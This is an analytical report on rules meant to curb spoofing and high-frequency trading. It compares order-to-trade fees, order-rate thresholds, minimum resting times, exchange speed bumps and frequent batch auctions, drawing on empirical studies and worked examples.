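The Italian fee affected very few firms directly. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, cite research by the Italian regulator, CONSOB, that found only seven of perhaps 90 firms had average ratios above 100:1. Three of them would have paid most of the fees. Once the fee began, these firms cut their ratios so sharply that the fee raised almost no money. Since €1,000 a day is little for such a firm, Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms also feared stricter rules if they didn't respond. CONSOB had decided on the fee and could have asked for a higher one.

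Friederich and Payne estimated the effect on liquidity by comparing the change in Italian shares with the change in similar French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Belgian shares. Depth fell relative to the foreign shares by about 20 percent at the best prices and about 30 percent across the best five prices. In the larger half of the companies, depth at the best prices fell by around 40 percent. Turnover fell by about 10 percent.

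Most of the liquidity that Milan lost seems to have disappeared rather than moved to rival exchanges, which had no such fee. Milan's share of trading slipped from 81.7 to 78.7 percent, but depth across all exchanges combined fell nearly as much as depth in Milan.

Price impact, measured over ten trades, rose by about 45 percent, which suggests that the lost depth was not just fake orders that investors were better off without. Orders that vanish before anyone can trade against them do little to absorb large trades, so losing them should not have made large trades move the price more. Friederich and Payne note that depth also fell at the best prices, where an order is most likely to trade. This is weak evidence that the depth was real, because the fake orders that Brogaard and colleagues counted in Canada were priced more aggressively than the best existing order.

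However, in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, Capelle-Blancard studied the same fee in the Italian market from 2011 to 2013 and found no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. The pilot study had also found wider spreads, using about three weeks of data after the fee and comparing against much larger foreign companies. That result disappeared when the researchers used similar companies and a longer period. The Italian evidence of harm is therefore fairly good for depth, but it depends on the method.

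The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada introduced its fee on 1 April 2012 to recover the cost of monitoring the market. Malinova and colleagues classified 94 of 3,516 traders as especially heavy users of messages. These traders sent about 82 percent of all messages, and their waiting orders supplied one side of roughly 48 percent of trades. After the fee began, they sent about 30 percent fewer messages, and the bid-ask spread widened by 9 percent across the market. Korajczyk and Murphy, in *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), also found that high-frequency traders' messages fell, by about 20 percent.

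As the worked example shows, the fee was small. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty explains the strong reaction. The regulator divided its costs among traders according to their share of all messages, and nobody knew in advance how many messages the others would send. If a few heavy users had left, the rest could have faced much larger bills.

Two versions of the study found that spreads widened across the market, but it is less clear who paid for this. In the 2013 version, retail investors paid no significantly higher spreads when they traded immediately, but they earned less on their limit orders. Institutions paid wider spreads, yet their returns from immediate trades within the day almost doubled. In the other version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2012) reported that retail investors paid 9 percent wider effective spreads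 and that costs for institutions trading immediately rose by almost 29 percent.

The main weakness of the Canadian study is that it compares April with March and has no comparison group of shares exempt from the fee. It adjusts for expected volatility in the US market, but spreads can change for other reasons. In the Italian study, spreads in the foreign comparison group, which faced no new fee, widened by about 2 basis points in the same spring, from an average of about 17. A researcher who compared only Italian spreads before and after the fee would have attributed this Europe-wide change to the fee. Some of the 9 percent change in Canada may also have had other causes, although the timing of the drop in messages fits the researchers' account.

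### What happened in Oslo and India

The Oslo Stock Exchange designed its fee to spare traders who supply liquidity. Suppose a market maker quotes $10.00 to buy and $10.02 to sell, then raises both prices by a cent because the share has become more valuable. The new buy order improves on the old one, so it doesn't count toward the fee. The new sell order is worse for other traders, but it counts only if the market maker moved the old one within a second of placing it. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, point out that at most half of a market maker's updates will count if it keeps the same spread.

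A study of the Oslo exchange compared shares whose daily order-to-trade ratios had exceeded 50:1 in early 2012 with shares that had stayed below that level. Spreads, depth and volatility didn't change significantly in the first group relative to the second. Trading didn't move to rival exchanges in a way that harmed liquidity in Oslo.

The study is less conclusive about whether the fee changed behaviour. Among traders who had a ratio above 50:1 in a given share in May 2012, the ratio was on average 36 percent lower in September. Among those with lower ratios in May, it was 54 percent higher. Chance alone would produce this pattern, since unusually high or low values tend to move back toward the average. For affected shares as a whole, the ratio fell by 11.3 relative to other shares, which is not statistically significant.

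The exchange told Jørgensen and colleagues that no trader had ever paid the fee. They argue that traders must have adapted, because some had order-to-trade ratios far above 70:1 before the fee began. But they calculated these ratios from all messages, while the exchange leaves out orders that rest for more than a second and changes that improve the price. Some of these traders may therefore never have been at risk of paying.

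The finding that the fee did no harm is also imprecise. The more precise of the two estimates is a change of 0.03 percentage points in the quoted spread, with a margin of error of about 0.23. That spring, spreads averaged about 1.9 percent in the shares with the highest ratios. A 9 percent increase, as in Canada, would be 0.17 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Oslo's results are therefore compatible with either no harm or moderate harm.

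India is the only one of the four countries where a fee appears to have improved the market. In 2009 the National Stock Exchange complained that some members were slowing the system for others by sending very large numbers of orders that rarely led to trades. It began charging for high ratios of orders to trades in share derivatives, with no exemptions. Aggarwal and colleagues compared single-stock futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at an agreed price, with similar shares that had no futures.

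The average ratio in the futures fell by 4.2, or 16 percent. The quoted half-spread, which is the cost of a small trade relative to the midpoint, fell by almost a third. Depth rose, and volatility fell. Prices became somewhat less accurate over a few seconds, but this effect disappeared over periods longer than 30 minutes.

Some traders moved their orders to a market without the fee. The ratio of orders to trades in the underlying shares rose by 0.33 from a very low average of 1.3. Most of the increase came from firms trading with their own money and from a mixed group of retail investors and informal fund managers. Liquidity in those shares did not worsen. An exchange that looks only at the market with the fee will overestimate how much traffic the fee has removed.

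India's second fee came in July 2012 at the request of the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, which was worried about the growth of algorithmic trading. It applied only to algorithms and exempted market makers and any order within 1 percent of the last traded price. Traders avoided the fee by placing orders closer to that price. The proportion of orders outside the 1 percent band fell by 13 percentage points relative to the comparison shares, but the overall order-to-trade ratio did not fall. The quoted spread and volatility fell, but most measures of liquidity did not change significantly.

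### Why the results disagree

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's results to its exemptions. India's second fee partly supports this explanation, since it also exempted orders that were useful to other traders, and it had little effect on liquidity. Exemptions can explain why a fee does no harm, but not why India's first fee, which had none, improved liquidity.

Aggarwal and colleagues emphasise that the first Indian fee covered every order and addressed a specific problem. Covering every order does not by itself explain the fee's success, because Italy's fee also covered every order and liquidity there got worse. The researchers themselves say the two fees had similar structures.

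A better explanation is who sent the messages. In Canada, the heaviest users of messages supplied much of the market's liquidity. In India in 2009, the ratio of orders to trades fell significantly only among the mixed group of retail investors and informal fund managers, not among institutions or firms trading with their own money. The Indian exchange was also short of capacity, so removing needless orders may have helped other traders update their quotes sooner. A fee on the same messages would help less on an exchange with spare capacity.

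Differences in method probably matter too. The Canadian study has no unaffected group for comparison, and the estimates for Oslo are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The Indian study compares futures with ordinary shares, so anything else that affected only futures in late 2009 would look like an effect of the fee. It also leaves out most of the largest companies, because nearly all of them had futures and the researchers could not find similar companies without futures. In Italy, the loss of depth at the best prices was significant only among the larger companies, so the Indian study could have missed similar harm.

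Direct Edge's experience suggests that exchanges can struggle to separate useful messages from wasteful ones. The exchange introduced a penalty for monthly ratios above 100:1 in June 2012 and dropped it after three months. According to Friederich and Payne, it concluded that the penalty discouraged traders from deepening the market in less active shares by posting orders at several prices.

### None of the studies measured manipulation

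These studies measured traffic, liquidity, volatility and the accuracy of prices. None of them counted spoofing, quote stuffing or other manipulation before and after a fee. Friederich and Payne say they have no estimate of how much high-frequency trading is abusive. Aggarwal and colleagues find that market makers lost less to better-informed or faster traders after India's first fee, and they suggest that unproductive orders had been causing those losses. A decline in quote stuffing could explain this, but so could a decline in badly written programs that were slowing down the exchange by accident.

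Better evidence was possible, because the Canadian and Norwegian researchers could link orders to individual traders, as Brogaard and colleagues needed to do to count spoofs in Canada. But their spoofing data end in July 2011, about nine months before the Canadian fee began. Repeating the count for 2012 could have shown whether spoofing fell along with messages. The calculations above suggest that it would not have fallen much, because a spoofer needs so few messages for each trade.

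### Order-rate thresholds in China and India

In 2025, China and India introduced thresholds based on how many orders a trader sends, regardless of how many trades result. The stock exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing adopted rules for automated trading that took effect on 7 July 2025. An account counts as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second or 20,000 in one day. Its owner must then report more information, and the exchange can charge higher fees and monitor the account more closely.

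India's threshold is much lower and is aimed at retail investors who connect their own programs to a broker. SEBI told exchanges in February 2025 to set a limit, and they chose 10 orders per second. An investor who wants to exceed it must register the algorithm with the exchange through the broker.

Both rules would single out the quote stuffer, who sends 20,000 messages in a second. The spoofer with six orders and five cancellations stays below both per-second limits and would have to repeat the sequence about 1,800 times in a day to reach China's daily limit. Coscia might have reached it, since his 450,000 large orders over about ten weeks come to roughly 9,000 a day, or 18,000 messages including cancellations, before counting small orders. But heavy users of messages in Toronto sent an average of 250,000 a day, more than 12 times the Chinese limit, and most of them were probably honest.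 A regulator can use a threshold like China's to choose which accounts to examine, but still has to work out which of them are manipulating prices.

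## Minimum resting times and delays on incoming orders

A spoofer can keep its order-to-trade ratio low, but it still has to withdraw its fake orders before anyone trades against them. A minimum resting time prohibits cancelling an order for a set period after it is posted, so the spoofer risks having its fake orders filled. A speed bump, a short delay that an exchange imposes on incoming orders, mainly affects traders who race to take other people's orders.

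### How a resting time exposes a spoofer

The spoofer in the earlier example wanted 200 shares at $10.00 and posted a fake order to sell 5,000 at $10.01. This saved it $4. If a real buyer takes all 5,000 shares and the spoofer has to buy them back at an average of $10.04, it loses 3 cents a share, or $150.

A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, shows when this risk is large enough to stop the spoofer. Suppose buyers who would take the whole order arrive at random, on average *μ* times per second. The chance that none arrives during a resting time of *τ* seconds is e^(−*μτ*). If each fill costs the spoofer *L*, spoofing stops paying when:

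(1 − e^(−*μτ*)) × *L* > gain from spoofing

With a loss of $150 and a gain of $4, the chance of a fill has to exceed 2.7 percent. The resting time this requires depends on how quickly large orders trade:

| Average wait for a fill | Chance of a fill in half a second | Expected loss | Resting time needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4.9% | $7.32 | 0.27 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 0.5% | $0.75 | 2.7 seconds |
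| 1,000 seconds | 0.05% | $0.07 | 27 seconds |

A half-second rule would therefore stop this spoofer in a busy share but not in a quiet one. The spoofer can also reduce its risk by posting the fake order further from the best price, although other traders may then give it less weight. Partial fills weaken the rule too, because a buyer who takes only 200 of the 5,000 shares costs the spoofer $6 instead of $150. If the gain is larger than *L*, no resting time is long enough to deter the spoofer.

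A minimum resting time has no effect on orders that would have stayed on the market that long anyway. For a one-second minimum, these include most of the large orders from Coscia's high-frequency competitors.

*How Effective are the Order-to-Trade Ratio and Resting Time Regulations?* (Dalko and Wang, 2018) argues that resting times deter spoofing better than caps on the order-to-trade ratio. In its example, a spoofer gets around a cap of 100 orders per trade by adding 11 one-share trades to 1,000 fake orders. Under a resting time, the spoofer couldn't cancel the fake orders immediately, so somebody could fill any of them. Dalko and Wang expect this risk to make cautious spoofers leave the market.

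They accept that a spoofer could move to less active securities or post further from the best price. Their article is a short theoretical argument with no trading data, so it supports the ranking of the two rules but can't show how much spoofing either would prevent. They also say little about what a resting time costs honest traders, which is the main objection to the rule.

### What it costs an honest market maker

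A market maker normally wants somebody to trade against its orders, so ordinary buyers who arrive during the resting time do it no harm. It can lose money, though, when news makes its quotes outdated. Suppose the market maker from the earlier order book completes 100 trades a day and earns $1 on each. Ten times a day, news moves the value of the share 8 cents past one of its quotes, and the market maker loses $16 if a sniper trades against that quote before it can cancel. It cancels in time in eight of the ten cases, so it loses $32 on the other two and keeps $68 of the $100 it earned.

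With a half-second resting time, the market maker cannot cancel its quotes half the time if it replaces them once a second, so about four of the eight escapes fail. It loses $96 a day and keeps $4. To earn $68 again, it would have to widen its spread from 2 cents to about 3.1 cents, assuming investors traded as much as before.

Farmer and Skouras want slower markets, but they call a resting time on its own "a terrible idea" because it restricts traders who post orders but not those who take them. They expect some traders to respond by posting fewer orders and taking more, which would leave less for investors to trade against and widen spreads. They also think a resting time would make spoofing much harder and let investors rely on an offer still being there a moment after they saw it.

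They estimate the cost by treating the price as a random walk. If *σ* is the standard deviation of price changes over one second, the standard deviation over *T* seconds is *σ*√*T*. A trader who takes a frozen order gains when the price has moved in the right direction and otherwise leaves the order alone. The average gain is about 0.4 × *σ*√*T*, as a fraction of the order's value. For *M* trades a year with an average value of *v*, the total is:

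*M* × *v* × *σ* × √(*T* / 2π)

Farmer and Skouras assume a billion European trades a year, each worth €20,000, with a one-second resting time and daily volatility of 2 percent. Over an eight-hour day of 28,800 seconds, that volatility implies a one-second *σ* of about 0.0118 percent. The result is €940 million a year, or 94 cents per trade.

They present this as a rough illustration and think anything from €100 million to €5 billion is plausible. The formula assumes that traders wait until the last moment before taking an outdated order, whereas competition would force them to act sooner, for a smaller profit. But real prices make more large jumps than this kind of random walk, which would raise the cost. The formula also counts price moves too small for a sniper to profit from after paying the spread. Some of the €940 million would therefore go to investors who would have traded anyway and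 happened to get a better price.

The estimated cost rises with the square root of the resting time, which makes it hard to compromise on a shorter one. Cutting the resting time from one second to half a second reduces the estimated cost by only 29 percent, to about €665 million, but almost halves the chance that a spoofer's order is filled, from 9.5 to 4.9 percent for the busiest share in the table.

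Farmer and Skouras would rather charge a fee for orders cancelled too soon than ban such cancellations. They would prefer to slow the market by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions.

### A model of how market makers would respond

In *Market Making with Minimum Resting Times*, Cartea and Wang (2018) worked out how a market maker should set its quotes under the rule. In their model, the market maker posts a buy order and a sell order at equal distances from the share's true value and cannot cancel them until the resting time ends. The value moves at random, and other market makers keep posting new quotes around it. If the value rises by the full width of the spread, the others' new buy orders reach the price of the market maker's original sell order. The market maker then has to sell everything it offered, at a loss of half the spread per share.

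The chance of this is 2 × (1 − Φ(*δ* / *σ*√*T*)), where *δ* is the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a spread of 2 cents and a *σ* of 1 cent, the chance is 0.5 percent for a half-second resting time and 4.6 percent for a one-second resting time. That *σ* is close to what Cartea and Wang measured for eBay shares in January 2014. With the one-second resting time, the market maker would need a spread of about 2.8 cents to bring the chance back down to 0.5 percent.

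The model predicts that spreads widen as the resting time gets longer. Cartea and Wang describe this as an increase in the "depth" of orders, but by depth they mean the distance between a quote and the share's true value, not the quantity waiting in the order book. The quantity on offer falls in their model, because market makers do best by posting the smallest order the exchange allows.

More surprisingly, a longer resting time raises market makers' profits, because the wider spread more than makes up for the losses on outdated quotes. This result is less convincing than the one about spreads, because market makers in the model gain nothing by undercutting each other. How often they trade depends on how far their quotes are from the true value, not on whether a rival offers a better price. Cartea and Wang note that an earlier model by Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam, with random resting times averaging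 500 milliseconds, predicts lower profits for market makers.

Some simulations are more favourable to the rule. Cartea and Wang describe one by Hayes and colleagues in which a resting time narrowed spreads slightly, but the simulated traders did not change their behaviour in response. In another, by Leal and Napoletano, resting times reduced the number of sudden crashes but slowed recovery from them. None of these results show whether the rule stops spoofing. Cartea and Wang leave spoofers out of their model and say the rule's effect on them is unclear.

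### The European Parliament's 500 milliseconds

The European Commission raised the idea of a minimum resting time in 2010, when it consulted on revising the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), the European Union's main law on trading. In September 2012, the European Parliament's draft of the new directive included a minimum of 500 milliseconds.

Traders objected strongly at a London conference the next month (Flanagan, 2012, *Minimum Resting Time in Europe Is 'Going To Be Awful'*). Owain Self of the Swiss bank UBS gave the example of a market maker in an exchange-traded fund, a basket of securities that trades like a single share. The prices of the securities in the basket can change thousands of times a second, but the market maker could update its quotes only twice a second, so it would have to quote a wider spread to protect itself. Farmer and Skouras make the same argument.

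Michael Horan of the brokerage Pershing predicted that under a half-second rule, fast traders would aim for 499 and 501 milliseconds, so the race would continue at a slower pace. His concern is reasonable because everyone can see when an order appeared and work out when its owner will be allowed to cancel it. José Marques of Deutsche Bank suggested that damage to capital markets could cost 5 to 10 percent of GDP, which seems implausibly high for such a rule.

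Most of the critics worked for banks, brokers or exchanges that earned money from fast trading. Jason Rolf, a fund manager, saw no benefit in trading in less than a thousandth of a second and wanted a limit on speed, though not necessarily this one. Britain and the Scandinavian countries reportedly opposed the draft, and national governments had to agree to the final text.

MiFID II, the directive that the European Union adopted in 2014, contains no mandatory resting time. It kept the requirement that exchanges be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. It also lets exchanges vary the fee for a cancelled order according to how long the order lasted, which is close to the charge that Farmer and Skouras suggested. A market maker facing bad news can pay the fee and cancel, whereas a resting time would force it to keep its order in place. However, a spoofer can also pay to cancel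 when a real buyer approaches. France adopted a similar tax, which charges high-frequency traders 0.01 percent on orders they cancel within half a second.

### Minimum quote lives on currency platforms

Some currency trading platforms imposed resting times, called minimum quote lives. *High-frequency trading in the foreign exchange market* (2011), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, found them on EBS and Reuters, the two main platforms where banks traded with each other. Both set shorter quote lives for the major currencies than for others. They also required traders to maintain a minimum ratio of completed trades to quotes and limited the number of quotes in a given interval. Currenex, a competing platform, had no minimum quote life.

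EBS once required quotes in five major currency pairs to last at least 250 milliseconds, half the minimum the European Parliament later proposed for shares. Euromoney's *EBS rolls out enhancements* describes mixed early reactions. EBS reported less trading from some firms that trade aggressively with their own money. Some banks still felt exposed to such firms, as one would expect from a rule that stops a bank from withdrawing an outdated quote. The article relies on a few conversations, so it is weak evidence for or against the rule.

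EBS could also penalize a trader whose quotes too rarely led to trades with a longer minimum quote life and eventually suspension, according to Euromoney's *EBS announces new trading rules to create fairer marketplace*. This spares most market makers a long resting time. However, it identifies offenders by their ratio of quotes to trades, which a spoofer can keep low.

EBS greatly weakened the general rule over time. FX Week's *EBS Live moves to 50 millisecond updates* reported a plan to halve the minimum quote life on the main currency pairs. By early 2022 the minimum was 50 milliseconds, and EBS planned to reduce it to 20, according to FX News Group's *EBS plans enhancements to make EBS Market Spot FX more effective*. EBS wanted to reduce market makers' losses on outdated prices so that they could quote narrower spreads. To discourage fleeting quotes, it planned to add a surcharge for customers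 whose orders at the best price typically didn't last long enough and also didn't trade often enough.

EBS shortened quote lives again in early 2024. CME Group's *Strengthening FX primary liquidity on EBS* (2024) reports that the average euro-dollar spread fell by 30 percent and the quantity on offer near the best price rose by 22 percent. Both changes fit the prediction that resting times widen spreads. But EBS introduced faster price data and smaller price steps at about the same time, and smaller steps can narrow spreads by themselves. The figures also come from the platform's owner, which wants to attract traders, and include no comparison with another platform.

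None of these sources compares the amount of spoofing before and after a change in quote lives. The closest evidence is in *Spoofing and Pinging in Foreign Exchange Markets* (Stenfors and Susai, 2018), which studied 2.3 million orders on EBS over three trading days in September 2010. In euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading, an aggressively priced new order made traders on the other side more likely to cancel their orders immediately. Spoofers depend on this kind of reaction, so these markets looked vulnerable to spoofing. However, the paper does not identify actual spoofs or discuss quote lives.

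Their data also show how much a half-second minimum could change a thinly traded market. In trading between the dollar and the Russian rouble, 78 percent of orders disappeared within half a second, before the best prices or the quantities at those prices had changed, compared with 5 percent for the euro and the dollar. Stenfors and Susai suspect that many of these orders were probes for hidden information.

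Removing all orders cancelled before the market had changed, however long they lasted, more than tripled the average rouble spread. A ban on fleeting orders could therefore make a market look much more expensive. Investors would lose less than this suggests, because few people can trade against an offer that lasts a fraction of a second.

### Speed bumps on IEX and TSX Alpha

A resting time makes it harder for a market maker to escape a sniper, while a speed bump can make it easier, depending on which messages the exchange delays. Suppose good news arrives and a sniper reacts a tenth of a millisecond before the market maker does. If the exchange delays every message equally, the sniper's order still arrives first and takes the outdated quote. If it delays only orders that would trade immediately, the market maker's cancellation arrives before the sniper's order.

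The US exchange IEX delays both incoming orders and cancellations by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. The delay helps traders who use pegged orders, which IEX reprices automatically when prices change on other exchanges, because IEX receives those prices without the extra delay. It does not help a market maker that updates its own quotes, because those updates are delayed too.

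Suppose IEX needs 200 microseconds to learn of a price change and reprice a pegged order, while a sniper's order could arrive in 100. Without a delay, the sniper would trade at the old price. IEX's 350-microsecond delay means the sniper's order arrives after 450 microseconds, by which time IEX has repriced the pegged order.

The SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in 2016, and shares began trading on the new exchange in stages. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) used these stages to measure the effect of IEX becoming an exchange and found no harm to the quality of the wider market. But IEX had already used the delay when it was a private trading venue, so the study can't isolate the delay's effect.

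TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced an asymmetric delay in September 2015. Orders that could trade immediately waited a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. Market makers could avoid the wait by using a type of order that never trades on arrival, if the order was large enough. They could also cancel these orders without delay.

This protects market makers from snipers, but it also lets them avoid ordinary investors. Suppose an investor wants 500 shares and sees 300 for sale on another exchange and 200 on Alpha. The investor sends orders to both exchanges at the same moment. The 300 shares trade at once. A market maker on Alpha sees the trade, guesses that more buying is coming, and cancels its offer before the investor's order to Alpha gets through the delay. The investor then has to pay more for the last 200 shares.

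Researchers disagree about how much the delay on Alpha affected the wider market. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay helped fast market makers on Alpha avoid losses to better-informed traders, but that trading conditions on other exchanges got worse. The Bank of Canada paper *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that Alpha's redesign changed trading costs across the whole market.

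Alpha lost market share after the relaunch. The delay may have driven investors away, but Alpha changed its fees at the same time. Because of the delay, Canadian regulators also stopped requiring brokers to respect Alpha's quotes when it had the best price. An exchange that adopts a delay alone may therefore lose business even if the delay works as intended.

EBS tried a third design, called a latency floor, which briefly held incoming orders and processed them in random order, so arriving slightly earlier no longer guaranteed that a trader's order would be processed first. According to WatersTechnology's *EBS Rolls Out Latency Floor For Currency Pairs*, EBS began a trial with the Australian dollar and Swiss franc in August 2013 and later extended it to all its core currency pairs. If a sniper's order arrives a tenth of a millisecond before the market maker's message, but during the same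 delay, the sniper would win only about half the time. This reduces the reward for being slightly faster, but snipers can still trade on outdated quotes.

### Which strategies a delay can block

A delay works against strategies whose profit depends on arriving a few milliseconds or less before somebody else, most clearly sniping. It is less reliable against quote stuffing, because the stuffer can still send 20,000 messages and slow down the market maker's software. If this makes the market maker 10 milliseconds late, a 3-millisecond delay on the stuffer's final order is too short for the market maker to update the quote before the order arrives. A delay doesn't prevent a trader from pushing the closing price, because this requires no speed advantage and the trader can send the order a few milliseconds earlier.

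A spoofer needs other traders to see its fake order and react, but it does not need to beat them to an outdated quote. A symmetric delay moves every step of the spoof back by the same amount. Because it also delays the spoofer's cancellation, it works like a very short resting time. For the busiest share in the earlier table, an extra 350 microseconds of exposure adds about half a cent to the spoofer's expected loss, compared with a gain of $4.

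An asymmetric delay could even make spoofing safer for the spoofer. On an exchange like Alpha, a spoofer using exempt orders could cancel a fake sell order immediately, while a buyer who might fill it has to wait. If the spoofer sees that buyer trading on another exchange, it has up to 3 milliseconds to cancel. The studies of IEX and Alpha measured trading costs, not spoofing, so there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

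## Frequent batch auctions

A batch auction collects orders for an interval and then executes them together at one price. Unlike the delay on TSX Alpha, it can protect market makers from snipers while treating everyone's messages the same, because the order of arrival within an interval doesn't matter. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second.

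### How one auction works

Suppose an exchange receives eight orders for a share in a tenth of a second. During that interval, traders can cancel their own orders but can't see each other's.

| Buyer | Highest price | Shares | Seller | Lowest price | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.03 | 300 | E | $9.99 | 200 |
| B | $10.02 | 200 | F | $10.00 | 300 |
| C | $10.01 | 400 | G | $10.01 | 600 |
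| D | $10.00 | 300 | H | $10.01 | 200 |

When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and how many they would sell at each price. The smaller total is the number that can trade at that price.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | 300 | 1,300 | 300 |
| $10.02 | 500 | 1,300 | 500 |
| $10.01 | 900 | 1,300 | 900 |
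| $10.00 | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |
| $9.99 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |

More shares can trade at $10.01 than at any other price, so all trades happen at that price. Buyer A, who offered $10.03, pays $10.01, and seller E, who would have accepted $9.99, receives $10.01. Buyers A, B and C get all 900 shares they wanted.

Sellers are offering 400 more shares than buyers want at this price, so the exchange has to ration the sales. E and F sell all their shares because they asked for a lower price. G and H split the 400 shares that buyers still want in proportion to the size of their orders, so G sells 300 and H sells 100. The exchange then publishes the price, the volume and the unfilled orders, which wait for the next auction unless their owners cancel them. If every buyer had bid less than every seller was asking, nothing would have traded.

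Citadel Securities (2022) points out in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* that rationing by size gives traders a reason to exaggerate their orders. If H had offered 600 shares instead of 200, it would have sold the 200 it wanted to sell. H's risk is that more buyers arrive and it has to sell all 600.

### Why the market maker usually loses a race

In continuous trading, public news starts a race to any quote it makes outdated. Suppose ten equally fast traders see the news at the same moment. One is the market maker, which tries to cancel its quote, and the other nine try to trade against that quote. The exchange processes one message at a time, and each trader is equally likely to be first, so the market maker cancels in time only one time in ten. Otherwise it is sniped, meaning another trader trades against the outdated quote before it can be cancelled. With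 *N* equally fast traders, the chance of this is (*N* − 1)/*N*.

The market maker in the earlier examples earns $100 a day from 100 trades. Ten pieces of news arrive each day, and it loses $16 whenever a sniper reacts first. Against nine equally fast snipers, it would lose an average of $144 a day to them and would have to widen its spread from 2 cents to about 2.7 cents to break even.

Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market for this. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so a market maker loses money on news that everyone receives at once. In most economic models, its losses come from trading with people who know something it doesn't.

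### How a batch reduces the value of speed

Suppose a sniper's messages reach the exchange 0.1 milliseconds before the market maker's, and the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. If news arrives 50 milliseconds before an auction, both messages arrive in time, and the market maker's cancellation takes effect even though it came second. If the news arrives too late for either message to make that auction, both wait for the next one. The sniper's speed helps only if the auction takes place in the 0.1 milliseconds between the two messages.

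If *δ* is the speed advantage and *τ* is the time between auctions, the advantage therefore matters for a fraction *δ*/*τ* of news:

| Time between auctions | Speed advantage | Share of news for which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 10% |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.01 milliseconds | 0.01% |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1% |
| 100 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 10% |
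| 5 seconds | 10 milliseconds | 0.2% |

In the third row, the market maker's expected loss on ten pieces of news falls to 16 cents a day. Very short intervals, as in the first row, protect the market maker much less.

Competition between snipers reduces the loss further. Suppose the share is now worth $10.10 and the market maker has failed to withdraw its offer of 200 shares at $10.02. If several snipers reach the same auction, one that bids $10.03 loses to one that bids $10.04, so the snipers bid the price up to nearly $10.10. The market maker receives that price and loses almost nothing. A sniper gets a bargain only if it reaches an auction before the other snipers do and before the market maker withdraws its offer.

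The formula assumes that news arrives at random moments. If a government always released its inflation figures a fraction of a millisecond before an auction, speed would matter every time. An exchange could avoid this by varying the timing of its auctions slightly.

### How much racing there is

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, because a failed attempt to trade or cancel leaves the order book unchanged. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses data that include the failed attempts: 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK-listed companies, over 43 trading days in 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two traders act on the same quote at almost the same time, at least one succeeds and at least one fails. The traders could all be trying to take the quote, or one could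 be trying to cancel it.

Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day in each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. These races made up 22 percent of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. With auctions every tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds would matter for only one piece of news in 10,000.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable when measured one second later. Six firms won 82 percent of all races. They did about 80 percent of the sniping but had posted only 42 percent of the quotes that snipers took, which means much of the money came from other traders.

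The researchers estimate that races cost investors 0.53 basis points on trades outside the races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The average effective spread was just over 3 basis points, so they conclude that eliminating races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent. Extrapolating to all the world's stock markets, they estimate a total of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

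The count of races is more reliable than the estimated savings because it comes directly from the exchange's records. It still depends on the time window, and the widest window doubles the races' share of volume to 44 percent. The 17 percent figure assumes that market makers would pass on everything they saved and that their other costs would stay the same. The worldwide total is based on nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

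### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that still used batch auctions as its main way of trading in the 2010s. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the time between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, which improved overall market quality according to *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018). In 2016, it proposed continuous trading as one of several measures to revive falling turnover (Taipei Times, 2016). It switched on 23 March 2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic was disrupting markets worldwide.

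*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that adverse selection increased after a switch from batch auctions to continuous trading, as we would expect if batch auctions protect market makers. Citadel Securities, a market maker with a financial interest in the answer, studied the same switch and concluded that investors benefited.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
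|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 largest companies | All listed companies |
| Before | November 2019 to January 2020 | Year before the switch |
| After | May to July 2020 | Year after the switch |
| Comparison | Similar Korean shares | Hong Kong market |
| Spreads | Effective spread up 5 percent, quoted spread up 13 percent | Fell, using volatility as a substitute measure |
| Depth | Down 3 percent at the best prices | More than doubled across the five best prices |
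| Volatility | Daily price range up 5 percent | Two-minute volatility down 18 percent |
| Trading volume | Up 6 percent | Up 95 percent, against 80 percent in Hong Kong |

Indriawan and colleagues' percentages are changes relative to Korea. They measured adverse selection by price impact, which is how far the price moved in the trader's favour in the 15 seconds after a trade. Price impact rose by 36 percent, roughly what one would predict from the London data. Races caused about 31 percent of price impact in London, so introducing them to a market without any would raise price impact by about 45 percent.

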